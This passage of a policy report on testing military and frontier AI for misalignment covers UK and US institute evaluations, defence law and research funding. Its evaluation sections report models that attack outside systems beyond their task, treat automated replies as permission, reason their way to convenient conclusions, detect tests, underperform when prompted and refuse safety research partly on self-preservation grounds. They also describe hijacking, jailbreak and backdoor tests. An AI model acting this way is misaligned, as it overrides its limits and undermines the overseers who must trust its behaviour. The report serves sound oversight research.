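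Simulations like these can reveal tendencies that an armed force should investigate before it relies on a model, but they cannot show how often the model would make the same choice in a real crisis. Part of the behaviour comes from the game's design. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, which may make compromise look like defeat, and models chose their signals separately from their actions, which encouraged bluffing. A national leader may have good reason to bluff an enemy, so this kind of deception isn't in itself evidence of misalignment. A model might also act differently if it recognises that it is in an exercise.

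Payne's tournament had no human players. A comparison with people would make its results easier to interpret, because people also take risks in wargames that they would avoid in reality. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

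### Matching a person who is wrong

The alignment score measures how closely a system's decisions resemble a human expert's and does not account for whether the patients survived, so even a perfect score does not show that the decisions were good. If a medic is biased, the system that scores highest against that medic will share the bias.

For example, in the case of the soldier and the enemy fighter, the rules of engagement require medics to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The unsteered model followed those rules and treated the enemy fighter. When the researchers set a target of 90 for ingroup bias, the system treated the soldier and gave group affiliation as its reason. The soldier's serious internal injuries might have justified the same choice on medical grounds. But the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment,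 and the steered system improved its score by relying on group affiliation instead.

The programme's defenders could reply that it deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is plainly wrong. They could add that imposing one answer on every medic would also be a choice about values, and perhaps a worse one. This is a good reply for a choice between staying with one patient and searching for others, but it doesn't cover attributes such as favouring one's own unit, where a rule may already settle the matter. To address this, researchers could first check every option against the law and the rules of engagement, then use the medic's profile only to choose among the options that remain.

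The armed forces would still have to decide whose profile to use. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared models with 25 physicians on 50 difficult cases, estimating how much weight each gave to four values. The study found distinct priorities among the physicians, but it could rule out equal weight for all four values for only 11 of them. Fifty answers were therefore too few to establish a distinctive profile for most of the physicians, which casts doubt on profiles drawn from six or 12 answers.

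When experts disagree, averaging their decisions doesn't solve the problem. If half of a unit's medics always stay with their current patient and the other half always move on to search for more, a system that matched the average would stay half the time and move on half the time, which reflects no medic's considered view.

Resemblance is also a poor measure of competence. Suppose one system shares a medic's priorities but misjudges injuries in 20 of 100 cases. Another misjudges injuries in only five cases but makes choices the medic would dispute in ten others. If all these errors are equally serious, the medic should prefer the second system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion formally. Trusting an agent with whatever problem arises requires near-perfect agreement on values, but delegating a particular kind of task can be rational despite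 significant misalignment if the agent is more accurate or has more options.

One alternative is to tell a system which errors matter most instead of asking it to imitate someone. In a study of civilian emergency triage, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini identified only 42 per cent of emergencies and referred 8 per cent of non-emergencies. It was in effect putting resources ahead of safety without being told to. Plain-language instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals moved capable models towards the stated priority. Senior officers could debate and approve such instructions before deployment, whereas a medic's profile may contain priorities that no commander has approved.

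## How do government institutes test frontier models for misalignment?

Before an armed force asks whether a model shares a medic's priorities, it needs to know whether the model will keep to its task and stay within its instructions. Two civilian government bodies test parts of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts models into realistic simulations and watches for sabotage or unauthorised action. Its American counterpart, which did most of the work described here under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published more on capabilities, security and Chinese models.

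### Access without legal power

UK AISI is a research organisation within the UK's science and technology department. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has no statutory right to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. The institute lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

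The American centre also works without a testing statute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* traces the centre's work on Chinese models to President Trump's AI Action Plan, a policy document, and describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre needs the developer's consent to test unreleased American models. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The centre can test many Chinese models without consent, though only after their public release, because the developers publish the parameters and the centre can run the models on its own servers.

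These arrangements don't oblige developers to act on the results. The results can still have an effect because they reveal a model's faults to its developer and may become public. OpenAI, for example, included early AISI results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. However, voluntary access can be withdrawn. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers.

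Access also varies in depth. Frontier models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In its 2025 tests, AISI could read this reasoning in full for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. By autumn 2026, AISI could read the reasoning of every model in its main comparison.

### What the testers look for

Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly, so testers create situations in which a misaligned model would probably behave differently from an aligned one.

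Government institutes can test for deception by checking whether a model hides its abilities. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Institutes can also look for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one evaluation, which was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, AISI says the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

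Government institutes test for resistance to correction by telling a model that it is about to be replaced or retrained, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment of 2025. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a co-author from AISI, added cases in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. AISI's most detailed published research examines whether a model will secretly sabotage work that it has reason to dislike and whether it will go beyond its task when the permitted methods fail.

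### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The first of these studies, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. A typical task was to write training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A model that objected to the task could deliberately do it badly without saying so.

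The researchers varied four factors across their scenarios: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant was the model under study, and whether a person was supervising. A second AI model played the user and simulated the output of any commands. If the assistant refused or expressed suspicion, the second model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

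An automated grader flagged a few cases of possible sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, in which the assistant had given reasonable grounds for suboptimal work. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

AISI found many refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy, sometimes on the grounds that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. In other cases they objected to training themselves without proper human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to help format scenario descriptions for AISI's report because the research involved deception.

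An open refusal is much safer than sabotage, because a supervisor knows the work is undone and can give it to someone else. Whether the refusals were misaligned depends on what Anthropic intended. A developer would probably want a model to ask for human approval. A refusal to help make models easier to correct is more worrying, especially if developers come to rely on models for most of that work.

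The institute was cautious about its result because a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, or in response to a trigger that the testers had not tried. The scenarios also covered only one route to harm, and the grader was hard to calibrate without examples of real sabotage.

### Would a model go beyond its task?

The second line of work followed the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by someone uninvolved in the test. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target may use.

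*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the incident. The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a list of the networks the model was allowed to attack. In the exercises, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They disabled the developer's separate filters against hacking to observe the model's own tendencies.

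GPT-6 Astra did so in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The researchers then took the ten scenarios most likely to produce the behaviour and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. An armed force that requires a model to seek approval would need to ensure that only a real decision counts as approval.

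In October AISI published a comparison of eight models on the same 100 scenarios, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 32 per cent instead of 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
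| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

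Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 didn't attack mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. The main reason for GPT-5.5 was that it expected an attack to fail, so its clean record may reflect a lack of ability more than alignment. A more capable model with the same inclinations could score much worse.

The researchers also returned to the original incident. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and works from that. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise, then either let it continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the target. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once the summary included about four pieces of evidence. In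 the simulation, it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Asking a model what it would do in a situation is not a reliable test of alignment, because the model can give the right answer and then act differently when it is in that situation. China's question banks would not detect this discrepancy at all.

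Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for deciding that its target was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the software's maintainer was not human, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it favoured convenient conclusions. Their evidence for that cause, which they describe as indirect, comes only from hacking exercises.

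### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The American centre's best-known evaluation, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Most of its 19 benchmarks measured ability. Three other measures attracted attention because they seemed to show whose interests the models served.

| Measure | What the testers did | Result | What it mainly measures |
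|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Hid an attacker's instructions in material the model read while working for a user | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow them | Security |
| Jailbreaking | Made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting past refusals | The same model complied with 94% of requests, against 8% for American models | Security against misuse |
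| State narratives | Asked politically sensitive questions and looked for inaccurate official Chinese claims | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American models | Politics and accuracy |

Some hijacked agents in the centre's simulations sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords. They plainly failed their users, but an outsider supplied the bad objective. The test therefore measures how easily someone can redirect a model, not what the model would pursue if left alone. A model that resisted every hijacking attempt could still sabotage its user's work.

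The narrative test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, iHLS reports. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading official claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. DeepSeek may have intended such answers, so they are not evidence of misalignment with the developer.

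Results in the centre's later evaluations depended heavily on the model and the language. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and gave it a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The centre had enlarged its question set by then and warned against comparing these scores with DeepSeek's.

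CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested the model in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents. The testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each task and route, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted custom-made attacks for longer than other open models, but not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but none of the ten practical exercises in building attack code, which left out the malicious wording. The assessment had no section on state narratives, and CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

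People can fairly object to CAISI's choice of comparison models. In 2025 the centre reported that GPT-5-mini, an American model, cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It had matched the two by performance, not by size. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI explained its selection rule, which left only GPT-5.4 mini as a comparison, and this time DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

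The security comparisons have a similar problem. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, the centre tested the closed American models with their developers' external filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded parameters and cautioned that results through the developers' own services might differ. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding which product to install, but less useful for judging what each developer achieved through training, because the American models' results also reflect their filters.

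The political questions tested only for one government's claims. A model that repeated the US government's account of a disputed event would not be penalized, so a low score does not show neutrality in general. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", which gives readers a reason to check the method. But Pan and Xu's independent comparison supports the basic finding about Chinese models' political answers.

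None of the findings the centre published on these four evaluations covers sabotage, resistance to correction or action beyond a task. This gap is significant because the centre holds the models' parameters and could run simulations like AISI's on them without anyone's permission. More questions about Chinese politics would not fill the gap. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

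### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing will still pass the test.

AISI uses two methods to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. It counts how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and it asks models to tell tests from real work. In the sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36 per cent of cases when it reasoned before acting, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17 per cent.

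The researchers tried to make their simulation more realistic by copying the tools and habits of a real coding assistant. They then mixed simulated transcripts with records of their own staff's work and tested whether models could tell them apart. On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulation only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios because the situations were unusually sensitive. More realistic details cannot remove that clue, because a test of whether a model would act against its developer has to give it an opportunity to do so, and such opportunities are rare in everyday work.

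By autumn 2026, newer models were more aware of being tested. In AISI's eight-model comparison, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards it identified one 45 per cent of the time. Anthropic's later models were much more aware of being tested, and they also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether these models were better aligned or better at spotting the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness had risen within months from almost nothing to near American levels.

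A model may also infer that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that its alignment is being tested. This can bias results the other way, because the model may do things it would not do to real people. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. Its attack rate might therefore be lower in a real exercise.

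AISI still counts such behaviour against a model, for good reason. GPT-6 Astra broke its instructions whether or not the target was real, and some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. Outside tests, models also sometimes treat real situations as simulated. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 called a real person simulated while attacking that person's project.

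A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness weakens a clean result. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some particular misaligned tendency. Their test exposes such a model 90 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise it, and an aligned model always passes. If *r* is the chance that a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well, its chance of passing is

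*m* = 1 − 0.9(1 − *r*)

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)

If models never recognise the test, a pass cuts the officials' estimate of the chance of misalignment from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If *r*, the probability that a misaligned model recognises the test, is 0.5, the estimate falls only to 12 per cent. If *r* is 0.8, it falls only to 17 per cent, so the pass provides almost no information. Officials do not know *r*, because testers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but not how often it suspects one without writing so.

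### Evidence beyond behaviour

Passing a test would not prove that a model is aligned, even if the model could not tell it was being tested. Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of its 300 runs, but these covered only 100 scenarios, each run three times. If one treats only the scenarios as independent, the result rules out an attack rate above 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That bound applies only to similar simulated hacking exercises, not to tasks such as planning supply routes or summarising intelligence.

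Evaluators therefore want other kinds of evidence. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026. The report examines five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, the activity inside its network, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest about itself. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

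The models' written reasoning has been the most useful supplement so far. AISI used it to distinguish models that held back on principle from those that met an obstacle. But the reasoning comes from the model being tested, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no sure way to verify it.

Training records could help explain why a model behaves as it does, which tests cannot. If training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks based on false assumptions, the records might show which exercises did so, and the developer could change them. Without the records, AISI could only offer a hypothesis, and it recommended further work by researchers who have access to them. Some developers already examine this evidence themselves. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed its training environments and data, and tested how well it monitored reinforcement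 learning. It also considered whether training might have taught the model to look good on the company's own measures.

Researchers who study internal representations look for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to particular ideas. In principle, they could detect that a model is treating a situation as a test even if it never writes this down, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. That would directly address the weakness in AISI's comparison of older and newer Claude models. The method is still immature, and a pattern that tracks an idea in one model may not track it in another.

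Testers can study the internal activity of any model whose parameters they hold, including the Chinese ones. For closed models, they need the developer's help, and only the developer has the training records. AISI was able to investigate Mythos 5 as far as it did because Anthropic agreed to share and discuss findings. A developer that refused would not have broken any publicly known agreement.

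## What laws and research funds do governments use to get aligned systems?

Congress has ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to assess the AI models they use, though it has not given the American testing centre the power to demand models from developers. The orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might fail on their own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

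### Three orders to assess AI

| Section | Who must act | What Congress ordered | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A Pentagon team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer | A common framework for assessing AI models, then an assessment of every major system | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A policy and strategy for advanced AI, with an analysis of adversaries' plans | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |
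| 6603 | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer | Testing standards in proportion to risk, and secure places to test models before buying them | None |

ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the first of these orders. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. Congress did not mention alignment or set a pass mark, so the team could comply with or without tests for sabotage and unauthorised action like those of the UK AI Security Institute. The framework must also let the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments, so a civilian test for misalignment could count if the American centre developed one.

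The required assessments cover only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year and are tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for the whole department could easily qualify, but a planning tool that 40 officers use to propose targets would not, however serious its errors. Nor would a research system that the armed forces have not yet fielded. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such exclusions may leave out some of the most powerful and consequential systems. The team must also write guidelines for future models and match the depth of assessment to the risk, so it could choose to cover smaller systems.

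The timetable is slow by industry standards. A system that the Pentagon fielded in January 2026 could be in use for two years before the law requires anyone to assess it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they could bring in new models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the framework is due. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of reaching each milestone but need not tell the public, and the team's progress is unclear from the public record.

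Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to forecast how artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, might develop and affect military operations. The committee's strategy must include ethical, policy and technical safeguards that preserve "appropriate human decision-making". But Congress provided no staff or budget and required only one meeting every three months, so the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on his plans. The committee will exist for 11 months after the report, and its work in that time may matter more than the report.

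The *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, from the Senate Intelligence Committee, explains that the intelligence agencies' order comes from their own annual act, which Congress made part of the defence act. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the standards must cover qualities such as safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The uses Congress named are machine translation and object detection and recognition. That list is not exhaustive, but it fits the AI of a few years ago better than agents that search files and act on what they find.

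Section 6603 states that it does not authorise intelligence officers to make a supplier alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This prevents officers from citing the section as authority for such a demand, but does not ban the demand itself. The section sets no deadline for the agencies to issue standards, and it is unclear whether they have issued any.

Section 1532 of the act affects purchases more directly. It forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The defence secretary can make exceptions for research and testing, so government scientists can still study Chinese models. Section 1061 writes into law the requirement to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives its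 directive on autonomous weapons.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors, covering threats such as data poisoning. The Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth's strategy, issued three weeks after the act became law, stated a conclusion about a similar tradeoff without weighing the two sides. A status report to Congress on the standards was due in June 2026.

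### What the 2027 act may add

The Arms Control Association describes the rules on autonomous weapons and military AI that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The rules would write the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what a system must do to meet it. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would help investigators tell a wrong objective from a simple mistake, if the logged reasoning matches what the system did.

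The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show whether errors tend in the same direction. A single unit would struggle to notice this. The office that would have to check these weapons under realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

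The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill lists security standards for AI agents and an order to deploy such agents across the Pentagon "at scale and speed". The committee also wants a study of whether reliance on AI erodes soldiers' skills. Losing those skills could weaken human control, because an operator who can no longer do the job may not recognise when a system does it wrongly.

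The House draft takes a lighter approach to weapons. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomy policy and would require procedures to identify which commanders authorise, supervise and end an attack. But it would also fill a gap in the existing directive, which does not cover software that writes a battle plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft calls for guidelines on AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force.

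The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems and rules on autonomy for uncrewed ships. It also provides for a central repository of test facilities and regional test hubs, an idea from a draft by the House Armed Services Committee. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. The bill was not yet law at that point, and only the enacted text will settle which chamber's rules on weapons apply.

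### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before his memorandum on AI in national security. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order imposes duties on agencies but not on developers (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

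Most of those duties concern cyber defence. Trump gave the Pentagon and the officials responsible for national security systems 30 days to make it a priority. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The homeland security department was to help local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

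Trump also ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then choose to:

- ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

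The rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so it would cover a highly capable model that never leaves its task but might not cover a weaker one that breaks into outside systems whenever it can. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, placed the duty of care on developers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him urging them to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could use as weapons.

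Officials had until about 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. On 5 August, soon after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Companies were pitching ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue, and lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The measures may be the voluntary scheme itself, though nothing public confirms this. The White House had reportedly completed the scheme by September but not released it. Because the government has not published the measures, outsiders cannot tell whether they deal with models that exceed their instructions or only with the security of the places where companies test models.

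### Public money for research

The largest government-led fund devoted to alignment by name is probably the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, British research councils, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers can apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors can back start-ups. The board that guides the project includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

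The topics range from computer science to cognitive science. They include ways to keep systems transparent and responsive to oversight, and to keep them following people's goals as they become more capable. By February 2026, further contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the fund to about £27 million. The institute had by then chosen some 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most about £450,000 each. It is too early to judge which methods work.

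Developers have reasons to contribute, since they need the results and have the computing power. But this creates a conflict of interest, because companies help pay for research into their own products' faults. The institute can limit this conflict by letting independent reviewers choose the projects and by publishing unwelcome findings.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, takes a more specific approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The idea is to get a guarantee about what a system does without having to learn what its network wants. For an electricity grid, it would work as follows:

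1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as the frequency leaving a safe range.
2. An AI system proposes a way of controlling the grid, together with a proof that it meets the requirement.
3. A much simpler program checks the proof and rejects the proposal if any step fails.

A sound checker would block unsafe proposals even from an AI system with the wrong objective, but this guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the engineers' model is. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well, so their model may be adequate there, but an enemy in war would look for whatever the model left out. It is also difficult to write a precise requirement that an intelligence summary not mislead.

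American defence and intelligence agencies have concentrated on protecting AI from deliberate attacks. DARPA's GARD programme developed defences against inputs altered to fool a model, such as doctored images. Its SABER programme is building a team to attack the AI in battlefield systems and find its weaknesses. TrojAI, which the intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2019, gave researchers trained models, some of which contained a hidden trigger, and scored how well they identified the compromised ones. This is useful preparation for detecting misalignment, because a misaligned model may also behave badly only in rare conditions. But TrojAI's testers knew which models were compromised because they had planted the triggers, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of the goals a model picks up during ordinary training.

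Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with alignment. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. The plan did not specify a budget.

These amounts are small compared with the industry's spending. Developers do not publish comparable figures for alignment, so only rough comparisons are possible. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million was worth about $20 million, a tenth of the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that training a leading model cost about $100 million and that some models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Companies' promises do not reliably show what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by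 then to controlling highly capable AI, but Fortune reported the following year that the team responsible never received it.

Public money can still help by paying for work that developers have little reason to do, such as testing a competitor's method or publishing a negative result. But academics without access to frontier models may have to test their ideas on weaker ones.

### Why the EU's AI Act leaves out the armed forces

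The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators exempted these systems because they considered international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of force, and because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

The word "exclusively" means that a route planner that only an army uses is outside the act. If a civil protection agency later uses the same planner to deliver flood relief, the act covers that use. A company that sells one version to both customers must comply for its civilian sales, and the army may benefit from the testing.

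Military systems remain subject to the laws of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law. National defence rules also apply, as do NATO's principles in member states. Human rights law limits what intelligence agencies may do. None of these sets out how to test a model for misalignment. A lawyer reviewing a weapon under the 1977 treaty has to ask whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but must rely on the engineers' evidence that it will keep doing so outside the test range.

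The exclusion is easiest to defend for weapons, since EU institutions have little military expertise and no command over national forces. Surveillance is a harder case, because an interior ministry might call an ordinary policing tool a matter of national security to avoid the act's safeguards. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the EU's highest court ruled that invoking national security does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Companies that supply such tools may therefore have less freedom than the exclusion's wording suggests.

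The act may also reach the armed forces indirectly. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among those risks. As worded, the military exclusion covers systems and their uses, so a developer that offers a model to the European public would still have these duties if an army also bought it.

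### Laws that governments have yet to pass

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human abilities or show certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the industry. The bill's premise is that developers cannot yet ensure that such systems stay under human control, so governments should not let anyone build them.

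The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That depends on how legislators define the precursors, and a list broad enough to cover dangerous systems early will probably also cover some harmless ones. A ban in one country could also let another country take the lead. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

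In December 2026, Business Quarter reported that the British government had chosen to seek international principles before introducing its own AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill three months earlier. The government wants to pursue the principles through its 2027 presidency of the G20. A shared standard would spare developers from conflicting national rules and might make them less likely to move elsewhere. Until Parliament acts, developers can still choose whether to give the AI Security Institute access to their models.

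### Which instruments change how developers train models?

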